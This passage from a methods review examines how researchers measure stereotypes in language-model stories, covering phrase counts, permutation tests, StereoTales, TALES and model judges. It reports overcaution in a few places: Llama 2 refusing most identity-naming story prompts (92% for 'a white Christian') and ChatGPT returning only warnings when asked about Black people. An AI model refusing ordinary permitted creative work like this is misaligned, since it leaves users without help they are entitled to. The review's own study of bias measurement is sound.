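The original difference for "walks down to the river" is 38 occurrences. In every shuffle, the group that receives the looping story has at least 38 more occurrences than the other, so the p-value is 1.

If the six occurrences of "eyes like dark almonds" are in six different stories, all six land in the same group in only about 3% of shuffles. The p-value is 0.03, so the phrase is now stronger evidence than the loop. It still wouldn't be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 5,000 phrases. With 500 stories per group, a phrase that never occurs for group B would have to appear in at least 18 stories about group A to be significant after that correction.

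Very small p-values require many shuffles. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.002, so no phrase can pass a cut-off of 0.00001, however strong the evidence. Reaching that cut-off takes at least 199,999 shuffles, and Mildenberger recommends millions. To save time, a program can run a few thousand shuffles for every phrase, then continue only for the phrases with small p-values.

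Mildenberger also tested the method on 1,844 transcripts from the Irish parliament, divided by decade. After he shuffled the labels, the standard test usually still found far more significant words than expected by chance, while the permutation test mostly didn't.

The method assumes that the texts in both groups are similar in length and type. If group A's stories come mostly from one model and group B's from another, shuffling the group labels across all stories will mix the effects of group and model. Shuffling labels only among stories from the same model and prompt avoids this. Mildenberger suggests the same approach for a collection of tweets and newspaper articles.

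Resampling, or bootstrapping, estimates how much the counts might vary in another set of stories. The program draws 500 stories from group A's 500, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some stories appear several times and others not at all. It does the same for group B, then repeats the process thousands of times.

The looping story is missing from about 37% of the samples and appears two or more times in about 26%, so a 95% interval for the phrase's count runs from 0 to 120. If each of the 120 occurrences of "rich cultural heritage" is in a different story, the interval for that phrase is only about 101 to 139.

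Bootstrapping is less suitable for phrases that never occur in one group. Because group B's stories never mention almond eyes, no sample drawn from them will either. Group A's samples nearly always include at least one mention, so the bootstrap would make the difference look almost certain. A permutation test gives a more realistic result.

### "More of the Same" and its adjusted prior

In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) found problems with Marked Words, the z-score method from *Marked Personas*, and tried to fix them by changing the prior. They mainly asked whether models describe women and men differently when the prompt doesn't mention gender.

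GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B wrote personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations. A program assigned a gender to each text based on pronouns and titles such as "Ms.", and it was right for more than 99.6% of texts whose gender was known. In most occupations, women made up a larger share of the characters than of real American workers.

To compare descriptions, the researchers generated texts until they had at least 100 about each gender for every occupation and prompt. This took about 1,000 texts on average. They left out occupations in which either gender accounted for less than 10% of the texts, and they didn't analyse non-binary characters because there were too few.

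Marked Words flagged common words such as "the" and "be" as significant. Its results also changed with the amount of text and with differences in group size. Both problems are plausible for a method based on occurrence counts, since a word as common as "the" can reach the significance threshold of 1.96 even when its rate differs only slightly between groups.

Mickel and colleagues' printed formula would also cause such errors, because it uses the reference group's total word count for both groups. A group with 20% more text would get high z-scores for common words even if those words were equally frequent in both groups' texts. This may be a misprint, since the printed procedure calculates the other group's total but never uses it.

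Their calibrated version changes the background corpus, giving generated texts a weight of 15% and the Brown corpus, a collection of ordinary American English, the other 85%. It also adjusts the size of each group's prior based on the group's use of a set of calibration words, so a group with more text gets a larger prior.

For software engineers, with prompts that did name a gender, the two methods produced quite different lists:

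| Group | Flagged only by Marked Words | Flagged only by the calibrated method |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 3 words: "back", "boy", "children" | 95 words, including "github", "startup", "analytical" and "jason" |
| Women | 4 words: "one", "being", "i", "been" | 90 words, including "resilience", "supportive", "imposter" and "ellie" |
| Non-binary people | 10 words, including "we", "should", "feel" and "be" | 93 words, including "activism", "empathy", "storytelling" and "casey" |

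The calibration removed 17 entries and added 278. Mickel and colleagues consider the new lists better, and the lists are easier to interpret. But the researchers chose the prior's settings to produce as many significant words as possible without including common ones, and they chose the 15% weight by comparing lists for software engineers. After this tuning, a z-score cutoff of 1.96 no longer guarantees a 5% error rate. Shuffling the gender labels and rerunning the calibrated method would show how many words it flags by chance.

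Removing common words can also hide real differences in how the model portrays a group. For example, "we", "our", "should" and "feel" may come from passages in which non-binary characters speak for a community.

The study then compared the words flagged when prompts didn't mention gender with those flagged when prompts specified it. In every occupation and model tested, the words for women from the prompts that didn't mention gender were closer in meaning to those from prompts about women than to those from prompts about men, and the reverse was true for men. The difference was significant for each model. Mickel and colleagues conclude that leaving gender out of a prompt doesn't remove gendered descriptions.

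Names may account for some of this similarity. The researchers removed pronouns before the comparison, but the calibrated lists for software engineers still contain "ellie" and "luna" for women and "jason" and "nate" for men. Embeddings tend to place women's names near one another, so names could make two lists look similar even if their descriptions differed.

Themes that recur across occupations are better evidence. When the researchers sorted the flagged words into 1,500 clusters, 1,346 were at least 50% more prevalent for one gender. That number isn't very informative, because a cluster that appears in only one or two occupations will often lean towards one gender by chance. The researchers narrowed the list to 30 by requiring a cluster to appear in at least three occupations for every model. Clusters with "empathy", "yoga" and "diversity" were more common for women, and one with "sports"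 and "basketball" was more common for men.

### StereoTales tests attributes, not phrases

*StereoTales* has some of the strictest cut-offs in this field, but it counts pairs of attributes instead of phrases. For example, if a prompt asks for a non-binary character and the story makes that character a painter, the story counts towards the association between non-binary people and the arts, regardless of its wording.

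Le Jeune and colleagues combined 79 attribute values, such as "Muslim" or "low income", with 36 situations, such as a job interview or a family dinner. This produced 2,844 prompts in each of ten languages. Each of the 23 models answered every prompt once. The researchers then filtered each model's results in four steps:

1. They used Fisher's test to check whether one attribute depended on another, such as profession on gender, with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.
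2. They kept only pairs of attributes with at least a medium effect according to Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one.
3. Within those pairs, they tested each combination of values, such as "non-binary" and "arts". Here they used the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, a stricter version that remains valid however the tests depend on one another.
4. They kept combinations with a lift of at least 2, or at least twice the expected rate.

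Each story counts only once for a given combination, so a repetitive story can't inflate the result as it can in a phrase count. Combining all languages yielded 784 associations, and analyzing each language separately yielded 1,469. Together these make 1,580 different associations.

The researchers asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether the associations reinforced harmful stereotypes. Each person rated 50 associations, and each association received about eight ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4, and 118 of the 784 associations found across languages met this threshold. With so few ratings, the label can depend on one or two people. The link between rural characters and retirement counted as harmful even though its average rating was 2.9, slightly below the middle of the scale.

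The minimum lift can also hide stereotypes involving common attributes. About 60% of GPT-5.4's main characters are women. Even if every administrative assistant in its stories were a woman, the lift for "woman" would be only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, which is below the minimum of 2. The stereotype can still pass in the other direction if female characters become administrative assistants at least twice as often as characters in general.

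When each language was analysed separately, roughly half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two languages. French, Italian and Dutch shared many associations, while Spanish and Portuguese overlapped less. In English, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. They linked rural life to illiteracy almost only in languages associated with developing countries. With some exceptions, the models also tended to produce more harmful associations about groups that are protected minorities where the prompt's language is spoken.

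Some of these differences may come from the cut-offs. Each model wrote only 36 stories per attribute value in each language, compared with 360 across all ten. A real association might well pass in two languages and narrowly fail in the other eight. Pooling the languages revealed 111 associations that didn't pass in any single language, so at least some patterns were too weak to detect in one language alone. Before calling an association specific to English, it would be better to test whether its lift in English differs significantly from its lift in the other languages.

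Using language models to extract the attributes adds some uncertainty. In a check of 30 English and French stories, the models' labels contradicted the researchers' on 4.8% of labels overall and about 13% of profession labels. The raters were mostly White and all lived in one country, so Le Jeune and colleagues expect that they missed some stereotypes people elsewhere would recognize.

### Moving the cut-offs

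A researcher can test how much a list depends on its cut-offs by changing them and seeing what remains. Le Jeune and colleagues have published the lift and number of models for each of the 118 harmful associations, which makes this easy:

| Rule | Harmful associations left |
|---|---|
| Lift of at least 2 | 118 |
| Lift of at least 2.5 | 63 |
| Lift of at least 3 | 32 |
| Lift of at least 2, in at least 12 of 23 models | 24 |
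| Lift of at least 3, in at least 12 of 23 models | 8 |

Raising the minimum lift to 3 removes almost three quarters of the list, including the link between non-binary people and the arts, which appears in all 23 models with a lift of 2.9. It keeps a link between children and asexuality that has a lift of 116.7 but appears in only one model. The finding that models produce harmful associations holds in every row of the table, but their number depends heavily on the rule.

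Changing the prior can alter a list just as much. When Mickel and colleagues based their prior entirely on ordinary English, the distinctive words for female software engineers included "resilience", "imposter" and "workplace". When they based it entirely on generated text, the list included "kitchen" but none of those three words.

Reporting results at several cut-offs lets readers see how much the findings depend on the choice. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) did this in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, which tested whether words typical of ChatGPT became more common in podcasts. They counted the share of episodes that contained each word, so repetition within an episode made no difference. The average growth measure was 0.030 for the 1% of words most typical of ChatGPT, 0.025 for the top 2%, 0.015 for the top 5% and 0.013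 for the top 10%. To see what growth to expect by chance, they also shuffled the scores for how typical each word was of ChatGPT. The result doesn't depend on a convenient choice of cut-off, and the steady decline fits their explanation that ChatGPT influences how people speak.

The same kind of test works for the invented corpus. Suppose a researcher tries a minimum count of 5, 10 or 20, a z-score of 1.96 or 4.4, and a ratio of 2 or 3. That makes 12 combinations:

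| Phrase | Combinations passed, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| "cultural heritage" | 12 |
| "rich cultural heritage" | 12 |
| "walks down to the river" | 6 |
| "warm smile" | 0 |
| "eyes like dark almonds" | 0 |

If the researcher counts stories instead of occurrences, the looping phrase passes none of the 12 instead of 6, while both heritage phrases still pass all 12 as long as their occurrences are spread over many stories. The almond eyes phrase fails either way, but its appearance in six stories about one group and none about the other may still be worth following up. The researcher could generate 500 new stories about each group and test only that phrase, without having to correct for the other 4,999.

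## From a ranked list to a claim of bias

Suppose that "rich cultural heritage" has passed every check so far. It occurs 120 times in the stories about group A and 10 times in those about group B, nearly always in a different story, and the difference is still significant after correction. A researcher might now conclude that the model is biased against group A. That conclusion depends on five further claims, and the counts don't directly support any of them:

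| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The phrase describes a person from the group | The sentences in which it occurs |
| It isn't true by definition, or simply accurate | How common the trait really is, inside and outside the group |
| It expresses a stereotype | People who recognize the belief, or research that documents it |
| It is demeaning or limiting | The judgement of people from the group, and what else the model writes about them |
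| Readers meet it in ordinary use | Texts from prompts like those that people really write |

### How each claim can fail

"Rich cultural heritage" may not support even the first claim. In "her village has a rich cultural heritage", the phrase describes the village, not the woman. A phrase can also come from a prejudiced character. In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2024) had the Swedish model GPT-SW3 write 900 stories each about Black, white and Arab characters. "Terrorist" appears in four of the stories about Arabs, and each time another character uses it to insult the main one. Someone who saw only the count might think that the model portrays Arabs as terrorists, when these stories portray them as targets of racism.

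Pan and colleagues' filter for definitional phrases would keep "speaks Norwegian" in a list for Norwegians, because a Dane can speak Norwegian too, but the phrase is hardly evidence of bias. Statistics can settle such cases for languages and occupations, but not for a trait like a warm smile, because there are no statistics on how many people have one.

The third claim is easy to make up after the fact. GPT-SW3's Black characters tended to play basketball, its white characters baseball and pickleball, and its Arab characters football and chess. Playing basketball is a familiar stereotype of Black Americans, but playing chess isn't an obvious stereotype of Arabs and may just be specific to this model's output. A researcher could test whether a phrase matches a stereotype by showing it to people and asking them to guess the group. If their guesses are no better than chance, the phrase probably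 doesn't match a widely shared belief.

A phrase can be demeaning or limiting even if it sounds flattering, as Cheng and colleagues argued about compliments such as "resilient". The ratings in *StereoTales* show how much that judgment can depend on a few raters. A compliment can also be limiting because of what it replaces. Calling female doctors "warm" does no harm if the model calls them skilled as often as it does male doctors, but it becomes part of a stereotype if the model mostly calls the women warm and the men skilled. A researcher therefore has to compare the full descriptions.

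The last claim fails if the prompts are unlike what people normally ask for, or if the model usually refuses them. In Devinney and colleagues' English experiment, Meta's Llama 2 wholly or partly refused 55% of the prompts that named an identity. The rate was 10% for "a man" and 92% for "a white Christian". A list of phrases for white Christians would come from the few prompts the model answered, while an ordinary user would mostly see refusals.

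Even if readers see a phrase, it may not change what they believe. *Stereo-Typing* (Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 990 people that a chatbot with a humanlike typing animation increased women's belief in the false stereotype that men outperform them in mathematics. So chatbots can influence such beliefs, but the experiment tested the animation rather than the frequency of any phrase.

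### The same stereotype in different words

Counting also misses stereotypes that never produce a frequent phrase. Suppose that in one story Margaret hands George the bill to work out the tip, in another she drops physics after the first test, and in a third she counts on her fingers at the till. All three imply that she is bad at maths, but they share no descriptive phrase. Merging phrases with similar meanings wouldn't help much, because the stories convey the stereotype through events.

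Pan, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *What's Not Said Still Hurts*, built a test around this problem. They took 1,547 pairs of opposite ideas, such as "good at math" and "bad at math", from existing bias tests. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote an opening scene and two possible continuations, each implying one of the ideas without stating it. The tested model then chose a continuation at least ten times for a character from each of two groups. The score is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model chose the same continuation for each group.

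GPT-4o scored −0.0008 on BBQ, where 0 means no bias and the scale runs from −1 to 1. It averaged 66.93 out of 100 on the new test for 477 ideas that appear in both tests. The researchers conclude that models avoid bias when the wording makes it obvious but still show it in descriptions.

The conclusion is plausible, but the contrast between the two numbers is misleading. Opposite biases cancel out in the BBQ score but not in the new score, which ignores direction. BBQ also lets the model answer that it can't tell, whereas the new test forces a choice. The new averages include only cases with a gap of at least 20 points, so they can't be below 20.

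With only ten answers per question, large gaps can also arise by chance. A model that chose at random would reach a 20-point gap in about half of the cases, and the average gap in those cases would be about 29. The three Llama models in the study reached a 20-point gap in 41% to 46% of 103,649 cases, with averages between 28 and 29, so their results look much like random choice. GPT-4o's overall average of 69.5 is far too high for random choice, so its answers clearly changed with the character. But the test doesn't compare Margaret with another woman, so any new name might have caused some of the changes.

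The direction of the bias also matters. In *Beneath the Surface*, an earlier version of the paper, one of GPT-4o's strongest associations links women with entrepreneurial success and men with limited opportunities, the reverse of the usual stereotype. The researchers acknowledge that their score can't distinguish such reversals from conventional stereotypes.

### Implication and omission

A text can also generalize about a group through its style. Psychologists have found that people tend to describe expected behaviour in abstract terms ("he is punctual") and unexpected behaviour in concrete ones ("he arrived at five to nine"). Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, looked for this pattern in six open models. They asked the models for short texts about, for example, a German who is always on time, one who isn't, and one who hates mice. The texts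 were about equally abstract in all three cases.

Sommerauer and colleagues take this to mean that all the texts are stereotyped. It could equally mean that the models write abstractly about everyone, since hating mice isn't a German stereotype. They also found that when the models wrote as a particular kind of person, such as a conservative or a baby boomer, the wording changed but the texts stayed just as generic. Someone counting phrases could easily mistake the new wording for a real difference in perspective.

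Omission is harder still to detect, because the usual study design hides it. A researcher who requests 500 stories about each group will get them, even if the model would almost never write about one of those groups unprompted. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) instead used open-ended prompts set in the United States and inferred the characters' identities from the texts. It reports that names associated with racial minorities appeared 33% to 78% less often than those groups' shares of the US population would predict. Fewer than 3% of the stories depicted a romantic relationship that wasn't heterosexual. Names are an unreliable sign of race, but a list of phrases about these groups could not have revealed how rarely they appeared.

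### Who acts and who is acted upon

Devinney and colleagues combined automatic analysis with close reading, and their results show what each can find. Their method is still useful, though the language models they tested are now old. In the main part of the study, they combined 51 story templates with 41 descriptions of a person, such as "a Muslim woman", in both English and Swedish. They then trained topic models, which group words that tend to occur in the same texts, and used seed words such as pronouns to steer one topic towards women, one towards men and one towards nonbinary people. Finally, the researchers read the 25 texts that best matched each topic.

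The English topic models linked women with emotions, while the Swedish ones linked them with relationships and private life. Reading the English texts revealed a difference that a count of "anxious" would not capture. Trans women were anxious about harassment or not being accepted, while other women were anxious about things like presentations at work.

The close reading also exposed faults in the topics. Only a fifth of the texts in the English nonbinary topic had a named main character described as nonbinary or trans. The English topics also changed when the researchers retrained the model, apparently because they followed the story templates more than gender. The close reading covered only 25 texts per topic, and most sets had only one reader, so it can suggest patterns but not measure how common they are.

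For the Swedish stories about race, the researchers first tried something close to phrase counting. They listed words that occurred at least five times for a group and almost exclusively in its stories, about 100 words per group. The lists did show that Arab characters often lived in villages, but the researchers found them "not … very illuminating" overall. They learned more by searching for four words connected with violence and reading those stories:

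| | Black | White | Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent stories with "hit" | 57 | 90 | 85 |
| Violent stories with "pistol" | 37 | 13 | 11 |
| Violent stories with "knife" | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| Violent stories with "weapon" | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Main character is the perpetrator | 78 of 93 | 60 of 93 | 31 of 45 |

The first four rows add up to 107, 116 and 105, so judging by the words alone, violence seems about equally common for all three groups. But in the last row, which leaves out stories where both parties are explicitly of the same race, the main character commits the violence in 84% of the stories about Black people (the paper prints 86%, but 78 of 93 is 84%), compared with 65% for white people and 69% for Arabs.

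In 64% of the violent stories about white people, the other party is explicitly Black. Devinney and colleagues call this highly stereotypical. But white main characters are often the perpetrators, so many of the Black characters may be victims, and about half of these interracial stories describe the violence as racially motivated. Counting the attackers and victims of each race in these stories would show whether the model portrays Black people mainly as dangerous or as targets of racism.

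The 900 stories for each group all came from nine prompts, so different prompts could change the percentages. A parser could find the subject of "hit" automatically, but it would be less reliable for a story in which the main character "ended up in a fight".

### Do lists of traits predict stories?

Another way to study a model's stereotypes is to ask the model for them directly. In *What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2025) asked four models, including ChatGPT 4.5, for the characteristics of 87 social categories, such as nurses, immigrants and rich people. They sorted the answers into 14 dimensions. Two are aspects of warmth (sociability and morality) and two are aspects of competence (ability and assertiveness). The other ten are status, beliefs, looks, emotion, health, family, occupation, place of origin, deviance from the norm and membership of other social groups.

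*A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version with three older models, used a prompt that asked for 50 single-word characteristics that "most Americans would think describe" the group, for each of 1,366 terms. Dictionaries for all the dimensions covered 88% to 94% of the answers, but warmth and competence, the two best-established themes in research on stereotypes, covered only 54% to 63%. A test limited to those two would miss much of what the models associate with social groups, including health, looks and religion.

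ChatGPT described women more often in terms of sociability and men more often in terms of assertiveness. It returned only warnings for Black people, so the ChatGPT analysis excluded that group, although a model's refusal to describe a group may itself be worth studying.

Nicolas and Caliskan report that the lists predict the models' behaviour in other tasks, including stories about the same groups. This is good evidence that the lists reflect more than information about public opinion. Such evidence is needed because the prompt is about what Americans think, so a model could list "greedy" for bankers as a common stereotype and still write hundreds of stories about generous bankers.

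Any particular word in a list still may not be common in the stories. The strength of the link also matters, because with 87 categories even a correlation of 0.21 would be statistically significant, though it would explain only about 4% of the variation.

Results transfer less well between other kinds of test. In *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, Jin, Kang and colleagues turned BBQ's questions into story openings in English and Korean and had ten models continue them. The results were inconsistent with the same models' multiple-choice scores. A good multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence against a pattern found in stories, and a phrase count from stories may be just as poor a guide to the advice a model gives.

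### Readers who know the culture

Some misrepresentations are visible only to people who know the place. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) studied stories set in India. They first asked 24 people to mark what seemed wrong in stories about their own regions, then used the comments to define seven categories, including cultural inaccuracy, cliché and oversimplification. Next, 108 annotators from 71 places each read five stories by models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in English or one of 13 Indian languages. They highlighted problems, assigned each to a category and explained why.

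Many of their examples would look harmless in a list of phrases. One story has stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar selling chicken tikka, which would offend religious custom. In another, a temple priest is called Father Thomas. In both, the error comes from combining ordinary phrases. A cliché can even be accurate. One reader acknowledged that people in South India drink filter coffee but objected to calling it "a staple in every South Indian household" because many prefer tea.

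The annotators marked 2,925 problems in 540 stories, and 88% of the stories had at least one. These problems include spelling mistakes and gaps in logic, so the 88% is not a rate of stereotyping. Stories in the languages with the least training data had about four times as many problems as English ones, but language errors increased the most. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.4 in those languages, because the stories mentioned fewer cultural details.

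The same trade-off appears between models. Llama 3.3 had the fewest problems per story (3.5) but also the fewest cultural details (46). Gemini 2.5 Pro had slightly more problems (3.9) but nearly twice as many details (87), and readers found its stories the most relatable. A model can avoid problems by writing stories that could happen anywhere, so evaluations should count cultural details as well as problems.

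Each story had only one annotator, so the study can't show how often two people from the same town would agree. It also has no human-written stories for comparison, and people who have just learned seven categories of error might find some in a story by a local author too. The comments are still valuable because they explain what is wrong and other readers can dispute them.

A lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause of the models' mistakes. Bhagat and colleagues turned the annotations into 1,683 questions, and the models answered 77% of the English ones correctly on average. They did about as well on questions based on their own mistakes, so a model can evidently get a fact wrong in a story even when it can answer a question about it correctly.

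### Counts or automated judges?

One advantage of simple counts is that anyone can check them. A sceptic can look up all 120 occurrences of "rich cultural heritage" and argue about each one. The same program will also return the same counts from the same stories in ten years, whereas a company may by then have withdrawn a model used as a judge. Counting also doesn't require a list of stereotypes in advance, so it can turn up something unexpected, such as the villages in the Swedish stories.

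Counting is also cheaper than paying people to read the stories. Bhagat and colleagues paid each annotator 1,000 rupees for five stories, or 200 rupees per story. At that rate, paying for one reading of each of the roughly 650,000 stories in *StereoTales* would cost 130 million rupees, well over a million US dollars.

The strongest argument for classifiers and model judges is that they can respond to meaning. A good judge could recognize that the stories about the bill, the physics test and the till all imply the same thing about Margaret. It could also record who hit whom in hundreds of thousands of stories, and leave out insults that are presented as wrong in the story. Pan and colleagues' extractor had a precision of 93% on a small sample, which suggests that at least the simpler parts of this work are feasible.

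Judging harm is more difficult. The AI-testing company Giskard, which published *StereoTales*, reports that models and people broadly agreed on which associations were harmful. But the models rated harm linked to social and economic status lower than people did, and harm linked to gender higher. A study that uses a model to judge harm could therefore find that gender stereotypes are the bigger problem partly because the model rates them as more harmful than people do.

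Older classifiers can disagree even more. Leidinger and Rogers (2024), in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, gave seven open models unfinished questions such as "Why are [group]" for 171 groups. A toxicity classifier flagged at most 12 of roughly 2,050 responses for every model except Falcon, which had 162. Llama 2's responses scored 91 for sentiment, which measures how positive a text is, but only 29 for regard, which measures how favourably it portrays a group. A researcher who used only one of these two measures could have called the same responses either very favourable or fairly unfavourable.

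The study also used two methods to detect refusals, a search for openings such as "I'm sorry" and a trained classifier. With a safety instruction added, Llama 2 refused 99% of the prompts according to the first method and 51% according to the second. For Falcon without that instruction, the figures were 0% and 29%. The simpler method isn't necessarily worse, since Devinney and colleagues' refusal detector also relied on set phrases and agreed with human labels 95% of the time. A classifier needs checking against human labels for each model it evaluates.

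Human labels are an imperfect standard too. When pairs of reviewers checked some of the *TALES* questions, they agreed 78% of the time on whether a question had any cultural content. If people who know the culture disagree that often, a judge that disagrees with one of them isn't always wrong.

Current models are much stronger than most of those in these studies and would probably be better judges. They could still share the blind spots of the model they evaluate, especially if the same company made both. *Neutral Is Not Unbiased* (Ghanbari Haez and Dragoni, 2025) combined numerical measures with critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading concerned with power. It compared five models' responses to 100 neutral scenarios before and after adding cues about gender and age.

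Phrase counts fit well into such a combined design. For the invented corpus, a researcher could choose 50 stories per group that contain a top-ranked phrase and another 50 at random. After names and other signs of the group were masked, two readers would independently record who makes the decisions, who needs help and what the story implies about the main character. The first set would show whether the phrase means what it seems to mean. The random set could reveal stereotypes that never produced a frequent phrase. If a model judge agreed closely enough with the readers on the stories they had read, it could then look for those stereotypes in the remaining stories.
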